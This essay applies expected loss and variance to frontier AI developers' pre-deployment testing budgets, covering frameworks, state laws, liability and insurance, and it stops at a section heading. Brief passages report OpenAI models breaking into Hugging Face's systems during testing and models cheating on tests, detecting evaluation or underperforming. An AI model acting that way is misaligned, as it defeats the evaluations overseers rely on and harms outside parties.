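# Variance and expected loss in deciding how much a frontier AI developer should spend on pre-deployment safety testing

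## The spending decision, expected loss and variance

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, test them for dangerous behaviour before release and must decide how much money, computing power and time to put into that testing. The usual approach is to multiply the probability of each possible harm by the loss it would cause, add the results to get the expected loss, and keep testing as long as another dollar spent reduces that total by more than a dollar. This calculation gives a frequent small loss and a very rare, ruinous one the same weight if their averages are equal. The variance of the losses, which measures how widely they spread around their average, distinguishes the two. Variance could matter for AI in particular because a few improbable events may account for most of the damage a model could do.

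California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, with the results, by the time they release a new model. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The act's rules on these assessments set no minimum spend, so each developer decides how much to spend on them.

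### What testing consists of and what it costs

Pre-deployment testing covers the evaluations, red-teaming and audits of a model before its release, including the time and compute they take. An evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, people or other models attack the model to try to draw out harmful behaviour. In an audit, outsiders check the developer's tests and safeguards. METR, a non-profit that itself tests models, compared twelve developers' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common dangers it lists are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For biology, Anthropic measured how much its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model helped novices, how well the model could automate the work of acquiring pathogens, and how it scored on a public set of laboratory questions.

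Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, and lending it to an outside evaluator does not count. Losses can begin before deployment. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the models for safety. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on the finished model could not have caught that incident because it arose much earlier in development. A budget for pre-deployment testing therefore has to pay for containing the model as well as examining it.

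Compute is the testing cost for which public figures are easiest to find. The Hugging Face community article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of running nine models through nine benchmarks once at about $40,000, for 21,730 task attempts. Running everything eight times to get statistically reliable results would raise the cost to roughly $320,000. The article calls evaluation a "rounding error" compared with a training cost of $50 million to $100 million.

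Tests for dangerous abilities can run longer than ordinary benchmarks, and stopping them early can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only after it raised the limit for each attempt from 10 million to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A developer that stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks. AISI also found, across several hundred software and cyber tasks, that models need more compute to succeed at tasks that take humans longer, so the cost of testing should rise as models take on longer work.

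Some of the expense of testing goes to people and materials. The head of one evaluation company told Axios that making a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

Delay is harder to price and probably costs more than the rest. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list miclchen compiled from developers' and testers' documents with an AI model's help, reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. It also reports that AISI got three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and that METR spent three weeks on GPT-5. If a new model would add $500 million a year to its developer's revenue, a four-week delay forgoes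 about $38 million, before any saving on the cost of serving customers. That is over a hundred times the price of the eightfold benchmark sweep. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives no dollar figure, but it reports that tighter security for the environments where the company trains and tests models brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

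A large developer could pay any of these bills out of cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. At that scale, the limits on testing are more likely to be time, the supply of skilled testers, and how much the company thinks the testing is worth.

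### Expected loss and variance for a single event

The worth of testing depends on the losses it might prevent. Take the simplest case, a harmful event that either happens, with probability *p*, and costs *L*, or does not happen and costs nothing. The expected loss, or mean, is the probability times the loss:

expected loss = *pL*

If the same gamble were repeated thousands of times, the average loss per round would be close to the expected loss. In any single round, the loss is either *L* or zero.

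The variance is the average squared distance of the actual loss from the mean. When the event happens, the loss lies (1 − *p*)*L* above the mean; when it does not, the loss lies *pL* below. Squaring each distance and weighting it by its probability gives

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)²*L*² + (1 − *p*)*p*²*L*² = *p*(1 − *p*)*L*²

Variance is in squared dollars, which are hard to interpret, so people usually report its square root, the standard deviation, which is in dollars.

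If *m* = *pL* is the mean loss, the variance formula rearranges to *m*(*L* − *m*). For a rare event, *L* is far larger than *m*, so the variance is very nearly *mL*. An event that causes a hundred times the loss but is a hundredth as likely has the same mean, about a hundred times the variance and about ten times the standard deviation.

Engineers who set limits on industrial accidents and floods have long distinguished between expected loss and variance. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares an installation that fails once in a hundred years on average and kills one person with one that fails once in ten thousand years and kills a hundred. Both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year, but the standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1.0. (The chapter's variance formula fails to square the number of deaths, and its printed standard deviations differ from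 these.) Dutch engineers proposed a national safety criterion that counts both the mean and the standard deviation, arguing that the public minds a thousand deaths in one accident more than a thousand deaths in separate ones.

### An invented release with three harmful events

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and has listed three things that could go wrong, A, B and C. All the figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

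| Event | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| B | 0.02 | $1 billion | $20 million | $140 million |
| C | 0.0002 | $100 billion | $20 million | $1,414 million |

The expected losses add up to $50 million. A has a 50% chance of causing a loss that a large company would hardly notice. B has a one-in-fifty chance of causing a loss right at SB 53's property-damage threshold. C would happen once in five thousand such releases and would cost a hundred times as much as B. B and C have the same expected loss, $20 million, and differ only in the last column.

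The $50 million total also poorly describes the losses the developer will see. If the three events are independent, about 98 releases in 100 end with neither B nor C, so the loss is either nothing or $20 million. Most of the mean comes from the other two releases. A developer could go through its whole history of releases without losing more than $20 million on any of them, even though the expected loss on each was $50 million.

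### Three quantities that share the name

"Variance" can mean three things in a discussion of testing, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

The total variance, defined above, measures the spread of the loss that actually occurs, including variation due to chance. Even a developer who knew for certain that C has a probability of 0.0002 would still face a standard deviation of $1,414 million from C, because no amount of study could establish whether C will happen.

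The variance of expected loss reflects the developer's uncertainty about the probability of C. Suppose that experts find two accounts equally credible, one in which the model cannot cause C and one in which it causes C with probability 0.0004. The average probability is still 0.0002 and the expected loss is still $20 million, but learning which account is true would change the expected loss to either zero or $40 million. The expected loss therefore has its own standard deviation of $20 million, about a seventieth of the standard deviation of the loss itself. Information can remove only this part of the variance. A test that settled the question would be valuable mainly because the developer could act on the result, such as by adding safeguards or holding the model back. If the test showed that the model could cause C and the developer released it unchanged, the standard deviation of the loss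 would rise to about $2 billion.

Sampling error is the chance difference between the failure rate a test measures and the true rate, and it arises because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. For a true failure rate *q* and *n* independent attempts, the standard deviation of the measured rate is the square root of *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 1% of the time, three attempts will all come back clean 97% of the time. With a hundred attempts, the sampling error is about one percentage point, as large as the failure rate itself, and reducing it to a tenth of a point takes ten thousand attempts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) criticizes safety benchmarks that try each prompt once or three times, because so few samples cannot support an estimate of how often the model fails. It proposes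 repeating identical prompts many times, with the number of repeats set by the precision that the tester wants to pay for. The eight reruns in the Hugging Face article multiply the cost by eight but, if the runs are independent, reduce the error by a factor of only 2.8.

Sampling error is the easiest of these sources of uncertainty to reduce, but reducing it may do little to reduce the others. A developer could measure to three decimal places how often its model answers a dangerous question and still not know how often such an answer would lead to a disaster. This uncertainty is part of the variance of expected loss. Even if the developer knew its expected loss exactly, its actual loss would still depend on chance.

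### Why two developers might choose different budgets

A risk-neutral developer cares only about expected loss. Suppose it could buy one programme of tests and fixes that halves the probability of B, or another that halves the probability of C. Each prevents $10 million of expected loss, so the developer values them equally and would pay up to $10 million for either.

A risk-averse developer will also pay to narrow the spread of possible losses. Halving the probability of B cuts the standard deviation of its loss from $140 million to about $100 million. Halving the probability of C cuts it from $1,414 million to $1,000 million, a reduction about ten times as large. This developer would buy the programme against C first and would pay more than $10 million for it. How much more depends on the developer's variance weight, the price it puts on each unit of spread.

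Counting variance doesn't always justify a bigger testing budget. The example relied on the assumption that about $10 million of testing could halve the probability of C, but testing may do little to reduce a risk that is already as low as one in five thousand. If no available test lowers the probability of C or the damage it would do, a developer averse to variance has no more reason to buy those tests than one who is indifferent to it. The variance-averse developer might do better to spend the money on safeguards, or not to release the model.

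Expected loss already counts rare disasters. C contributes $20 million of the $50 million, as much as B and twice as much as A. A developer that leaves C out because it is so unlikely will calculate an expected loss of $30 million instead of $50 million, and correcting that error doesn't involve variance. Some of the intuition that companies should spend more on guarding against catastrophe may come from this omission alone. It is harder to decide whether a developer that has counted C in full should spend anything extra because the loss, if it came, would come all at once.

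## How developers set testing effort and decide on release today

No frontier developer appears to publish what it spends on testing models before release. Outsiders know more about Anthropic's costs than about any other developer's because of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. The figures that reporters and analysts have drawn from it do not include a testing budget.

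### Spending on compute and research

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, and earned $16.286 billion in revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that compute went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). R&D World, a trade publication, puts Anthropic's research and development spending for the half-year at $9.74 billion, more than Merck or Pfizer spent.

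None of these figures separates safety research from other research, or testing from either. Separating them would be hard because the same test can serve more than one purpose. When an engineer runs a set of hacking tasks on a new model, the results show how much more capable and how much more dangerous it has become, and the developer pays for the tasks only once.

Compute became more expensive over the summer. Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Short-notice compute costs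 Anthropic significantly more than compute it books years ahead. This affects testing because a chip running evaluations can't also train a model or serve a customer. If the company has to rent a replacement, the test costs the short-notice price.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI companies, has estimated compute spending over a longer period. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) estimates Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent a total of $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for customers. It also cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that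 OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. These estimates have no category for testing either.

The eightfold benchmark sweep that cost $320,000 would have used about 0.003% of Anthropic's research and development spending for the half-year. The invented release has an expected loss of $50 million, or about 0.5% of that spending. A risk-neutral developer facing that event table would never pay more than $50 million to test the release, because testing can't reduce the expected loss by more than that amount.

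### Proposals to reserve a share for safety

Some proposals set aside a fixed share of resources without calculating losses. In the best-known pledge, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team in July 2023 to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured to date, over four years. The words "to date" fixed the amount at its 2023 level. If OpenAI's compute has grown threefold a year, as its spending has, that amount would be less than 1% of the company's compute three years later.

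OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, cited people familiar with the team who said that it never received the promised share of computing power and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote on leaving that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

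In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues (2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. No developer appears to have adopted this target, and outsiders couldn't check whether one had, because companies don't publish their safety spending separately.

A third of Anthropic's research spending for the first half of 2026 would be about $3.2 billion, some 65 times the expected loss on the hypothetical release. No developer could justify spending that much from that event table, but it might argue that real expected losses are far larger, or that safety research benefits many releases while a test covers only one model. Either way, the amount set by such a share depends on the company's research spending, not on how much damage its models could do. The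 two may well rise together, since more compute tends to produce more capable models, but there is no reason to expect them to rise in proportion.

### How much time and access testers get

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that the time they got to study a model before release had fallen from weeks to days. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and reach its usage cap before they can finish a large or thorough evaluation.

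A short testing window and a cap on daily attempts together make rare behaviours easy to miss. Suppose the cap is a thousand attempts a day, and the model does something dangerous once in ten thousand attempts. In three days, about as long as AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6, testers would have a 74% chance of never seeing it. Over the 20 business days in the European code of practice, that chance would fall to 14%. More money would not help the testers in this example unless the developer also raised the cap or postponed the release.

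The developer decides how much testing to do and whether to release the model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give testers access to unreleased models voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". A tester who insists on another two weeks risks not getting access to the next model. Chan said this dependence leads to the short testing windows, the caps and even the costly benchmarks.

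More time would not solve every testing problem. Chan also said that models increasingly cheat on tests and detect when they are being evaluated, so testers have to guess how the same model would behave unobserved. Some tests have also become too easy. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, spoke of "a crisis in benchmarking" because once every model scores 95%, the score no longer shows which is more dangerous, and may only show that companies trained on the questions. Repeating such a test would measure the score more precisely without making it more useful for comparing the models' risks.

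### From a test result to a release decision

The twelve policies METR compared are safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they judge whether a model is safe enough to train further or release. Few work in exactly the same way, but the usual procedure is as follows.

The developer begins with threat models, which are plausible routes from an AI model's abilities to a catastrophe. For each route, it chooses a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would seriously help someone attempting it. Testers then try to find out whether the model reaches that level. If the model falls short, the developer can release it with ordinary safeguards. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, restrict what users can do with it, and decide whether these measures are enough. If they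 are not, the developer holds the model back.

Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison included capability thresholds, and nine included conditions for halting a release. Only seven included a stated intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Omitting this could undermine the rest of the procedure, because a model that underperforms in testing may score below a threshold it is able to reach.

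The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR used in its comparison, has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm; in biology, that means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and it then requires safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

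Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its framework has one set for misuse, another for models that speed up AI research, and another for misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. For each set, the company identifies the main routes to severe harm and the minimum capabilities a model would need to contribute to it.

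Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the version METR compared, matched each threshold to a set of required safeguards. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, added risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months to describe what its models can do, what threats follow from that, how its safeguards work and how much risk remains overall. Version 3.0 also withdrew Anthropic's promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, so METR's count of eight developers with conditions for halting development includes one that has since loosened them. According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

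None of these versions gives an expected loss, a measure of spread, or a probability of catastrophe that would rule out a release. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest. A model reaches the company's first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if the help it gives results in additional "expected harm at severe scale", but the definition has no figure for the harm or its probability. xAI's 2025 framework sets a numerical limit, but on a measured failure rate rather than the probability of loss. Under this limit, a model is acceptable if it answers fewer than one in twenty of the dangerous questions it is supposed to refuse.

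Developers describe risks in words rather than probabilities. Anthropic concluded in a 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its own models that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". A reader could take that as one in a thousand or one in a million. If the event cost C, $100 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million on the first reading and $100,000 on the second. Anthropic clearly regards the possible losses as large. It warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO*. But a company also needs the probability of a loss to work out how much to spend on avoiding it.

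Microsoft, which rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk, defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing. No one has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and a company that wrote "0.0002" in its framework might only be making a guess look like a measurement. But a company that uses qualitative thresholds still has to make that guess. When OpenAI's leaders decide that safeguards sufficiently minimize a risk, they accept some probability of the harm, which readers of the framework cannot find out.

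The frameworks would rank the events in the invented release rather differently from expected loss. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Events A and B fall far below that, and C comes close to it. A developer using this definition would test for C and largely ignore A and B, which contribute $30 million of the $50 million expected loss. To that extent, developers already give extreme losses more attention than a risk-neutral calculation would justify. But they don't state how much more they would spend to prevent such losses. Two models that could cause C, one with probability 0.0002 and the other with probability 0.02, might both cross the same threshold and receive the same safeguards, although the second carries a hundred times the expected loss.

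### What reviewers found missing

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would still have scored only 52%.

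The gaps they considered most serious were nearly universal. Companies generally did not set quantitative risk tolerances (the highest probability of a given loss they would accept), specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or search systematically for risks they hadn't yet thought of. Without a risk tolerance, no one can calculate whether a release is acceptable. For instance, a tolerance of one in ten thousand for losses on C's scale would block the hypothetical release until the developer had halved C's probability. The failure to search for new risks may do more damage, because an event missing from the table is left out of both the mean and the variance.

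The *AI Safety Index* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, examined companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute collected evidence on 33 indicators for seven companies, and a panel of experts graded them. In the summer edition, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Both reviews depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes little will score worse than it deserves. A developer could also score too well by publishing a well-written framework that it doesn't follow.

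### Legal duties

Legislators have begun to require some of this, mainly by making companies write and follow their own rules. Under SB 53, as METR quotes it, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how the company sets and assesses thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The company chooses the thresholds itself. The European code of practice goes a little further by requiring signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so they have to say in advance what a more dangerous model would look like.

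New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). California allows 15 days for incident reports. New York's fines for a first violation go up to $1 million, far less than the $38 million that a four-week delay cost in the earlier example, so developers that obey the act will probably do so for reasons other than the fine.

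Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the audits don't start until 2028. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, all signatories of the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline.

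These duties set a low minimum for testing. A developer has to run some evaluations to assess a threshold, but none of the laws specifies how many attempts to make, how long outsiders must have access or how much to spend. An auditor who compares a company only with its own framework will pass one that promised very little.

### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

In the clearest recent decision about safety effort, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could first improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

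The announcement was somewhat surprising because Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's S-1 prospectus a month earlier as playing down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety and saying it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The cost of slowing down unilaterally depends on how much revenue the next model would have brought in. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $17 billion, each 1% of revenue delayed by six weeks means about $77 million in forgone sales, which is more than the entire expected loss on the invented release.

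The benefit is uncertain too. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, while Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. But postponement is only part of what the company hopes to gain, and the forecast doesn't measure whether six weeks of security work will make the next model safer.

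Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. This puts a check before internal use, which can already lead to losses, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The wait is half as long as the period in the European code. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research, so by the company's own account the delay will hurt its business.

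## Deciding whose losses count

A developer has to decide whose losses to count before it can add up its expected losses. If event C in the invented release did $100 billion of damage, most of it would fall on people with no stake in the company, and no court could collect more from the company than it had. The developer could enter C in its event table as the loss to everyone or as the loss to the company alone, and the first figure may be many times the second.

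### The judgment-proof problem

The owners of a limited-liability company can lose no more than the value of their shares. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay in full what a court orders it to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would bring $100,000 of liability exactly like one that would bring $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Shavell also considers an electric utility with $100 million of assets that plans to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on making it safe.

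In Shavell's model, a firm takes care that costs *x*, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as it takes more. An accident does damage *L*, and the firm has assets *y*. Society does best at the level of care that minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

Under strict liability, where the firm must pay for any accident it causes, a risk-neutral firm with assets *y* smaller than *L* minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. Extra care then reduces the firm's expected loss by only *y*/*L* as much as it reduces society's. If *y* is small enough, the firm takes no care at all.

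Limited assets can also encourage a company to spend more on precautions. If it might go bankrupt, precautions are cheaper for it because it pays for them partly with money that would otherwise have gone to its victims. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2006) argues that this discount can never lead to excessive precaution when precaution only limits the size of the harm. When precaution lowers the probability of an accident, the discount is about equal to that probability. For C, that is a fiftieth of a cent on each dollar, too little to offset much of the incentive to underspend.

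### Event C when the developer can lose $10 billion

Suppose the developer of the invented release can lose at most $10 billion.

| Event C | Everyone's losses | The developer's own losses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if it happens | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss | $20 million | $2 million |
| Standard deviation | $1,414 million | $141 million |
| Expected loss prevented by halving the probability | $10 million | $1 million |

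The mean falls tenfold, and the variance falls a hundredfold because it depends on the square of the loss. A and B don't change, because neither costs as much as $10 billion. The expected loss on the whole release drops from $50 million to $32 million.

When the developer counted everyone's losses, aversion to variance led it to buy the programme against C before the one against B, but if it counted only its own losses, it would buy the one against B first. Halving the probability of either event would then cut the standard deviation by about $40 million, but halving B's would also prevent $10 million of expected loss, compared with $1 million for C. The developer would have to be willing to pay nearly $13 to remove each dollar of standard deviation before it ranked C as the costlier event. Weighing variance therefore does little for safety if the developer counts only its own losses.

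The limit also makes some safeguards worthless to the developer. A safeguard that held the damage from C to $20 billion would save the public an average of $16 million per release but save the developer nothing, because a $20 billion loss would still ruin it. The developer would even gain from swapping frequent harms for rarer, larger ones. B and C each cost the public $20 million on average, but replacing B with a second C would cut the developer's own expected loss by $18 million.

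### How much developers have to lose

For the largest developers, $10 billion is too low a limit. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI companies a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt. Trout thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would clearly survive and that many start-ups would not, but was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has since become far richer, and the $131 billion that Mowshowitz found in its prospectus would cover C, although the company has promised several times that amount to its compute suppliers. For a developer with $50 billion to lose, C's mean would fall by half and its variance by three quarters. No company could pay for an event that killed a large share of humanity.

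Trout concluded that limited assets weren't the main reason for developers to neglect catastrophes, despite having expected that they would be. The race for market share seemed to matter at least as much, along with founders' overconfidence and the ease with which rivals can copy safety research that one company has paid for. Trout guesses that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against accidents. This is only an intuition, but Shavell's model does leave out the future profits a company loses when it goes bankrupt, which for a fast-growing AI company could be worth more than everything it owns now. Competition can also make testing itself look like a disadvantage. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that added safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic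 IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

A company may also have a duty to consider losses beyond its own. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They could cite this duty to justify setting C at $100 billion. But the duty doesn't specify how many dollars of profit they should give up to prevent a dollar of harm to others.

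### What insurance could change

Anthropic warned about the limits of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Its insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

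Trout estimates that commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company, a fifth of the damage from C. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so the industry could pay for C once, but it wouldn't risk that much on one client. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which include many of the worst things an AI model might do.

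A risk-neutral developer wouldn't buy full cover even if insurers offered it. A fair premium, equal to the expected payout, would be $20 million for C, and $18 million of that would pay for damage the developer couldn't have paid for anyway. Shavell shows that a risk-averse firm will also refuse cover if its assets are low enough. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory.

Suppose the law required $20 billion of insurance on top of the developer's own $10 billion. The fair premium for C would be $4 million, so the developer's expected cost from C would be $6 million. If the insurer lowered the premium for a developer that tested well, halving C's probability would save the developer $3 million instead of $1 million. Trout has proposed elsewhere that the government charge developers for risks too large for commercial insurers. A fair charge for the remaining $70 billion would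 be $14 million, and the developer would then bear the whole expected loss of $20 million.

All of this depends on whether the insurer can judge how well the developer tests. If it charges everyone the same premium, it may create moral hazard, meaning that insured companies take less care because someone else will pay. A flat-rate policy that paid from the first dollar would remove the developer's $20 million incentive to prevent B without strengthening its incentive to prevent C. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would avoid this by having insurance pay only after the company had exhausted its own assets.

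Insurers dislike variance partly because regulators step in when an insurer's capital runs low, so an insurer can lose control of its business after one enormous claim. Trout reports that insurers give policies above roughly $100 million much more attention, partly because these policies make their losses more volatile. Compulsory insurance could therefore make a developer with limited liability pay for variance it would otherwise ignore, though only up to the policy limit.

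Trout finds that in other industries, insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks has reduced harm. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums to what it finds. Trout wants a similar specialist insurer for AI that covers only catastrophes and is ideally owned by the developers. The law would also stop a developer from meeting the insurance requirement through its own insurance subsidiary. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and could gain from a larger market for such policies.

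Critics doubt that insurers can price a catastrophe that has never happened. Trout writes that insurers have handled known dangers such as nuclear accidents fairly well, but were unprepared for the September 11 attacks and the long pandemic lockdowns. Semafor compares AI with cyber insurance, where heavy early losses led insurers to raise premiums, narrow their cover and build better models. But most cyber policies still exclude catastrophes or have low limits, so the precedent is less encouraging for catastrophic losses. If no one will sell the required cover, the requirement becomes a ban. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that uninsurable activities are already "effectively prohibited" for most businesses, because customers refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers.

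### Liability rules and caps

Changing the liability rule could help without any insurance. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a $1.5 million programme of tests and fixes would halve the probability of C. Under strict liability, the programme would cut the expected liability of the developer with $10 billion at stake by only $1 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it. Under negligence, if courts accept the programme as reasonable care, buying it would remove the developer's entire $2 million expected liability for C, so the developer would buy it. The rule still falls well short, because the developer would pay at most $2 million for a programme worth $10 million to society as a whole.

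The result depends on how courts define reasonable care. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) say in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts can demand more than an industry's customs. In 1932, a court faulted a tugboat's owner for having no working radio receiver, although few tugboats carried one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. Trout says, however, that courts mostly compare a company with the best practice in its industry. If so, developers could all test too little and still count as careful. An insurer with a monopoly might also prefer low standards, since raising them would expose its other clients to more claims.

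Kierans and colleagues propose that a federal body certify developers' safety practices, with a cap on liability as the reward for taking part. They base the proposal on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the maximum insurance available to it. But the cap would reduce the losses a developer counts. With a $5 billion cap, the expected loss from C for the developer in the example would fall from $2 million to $1 million. The proposal would improve safety only if certification prevents more harm than results from the developer's weaker incentive to spend on safety.

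Legislators could instead require developers to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell (2005) finds that parties with enough assets take the right amount of care and engage in risky activities only when the benefits exceed the expected harm. For C, though, each developer would need $100 billion, which would shut out nearly every smaller company.

### Why shareholders ignore most variance

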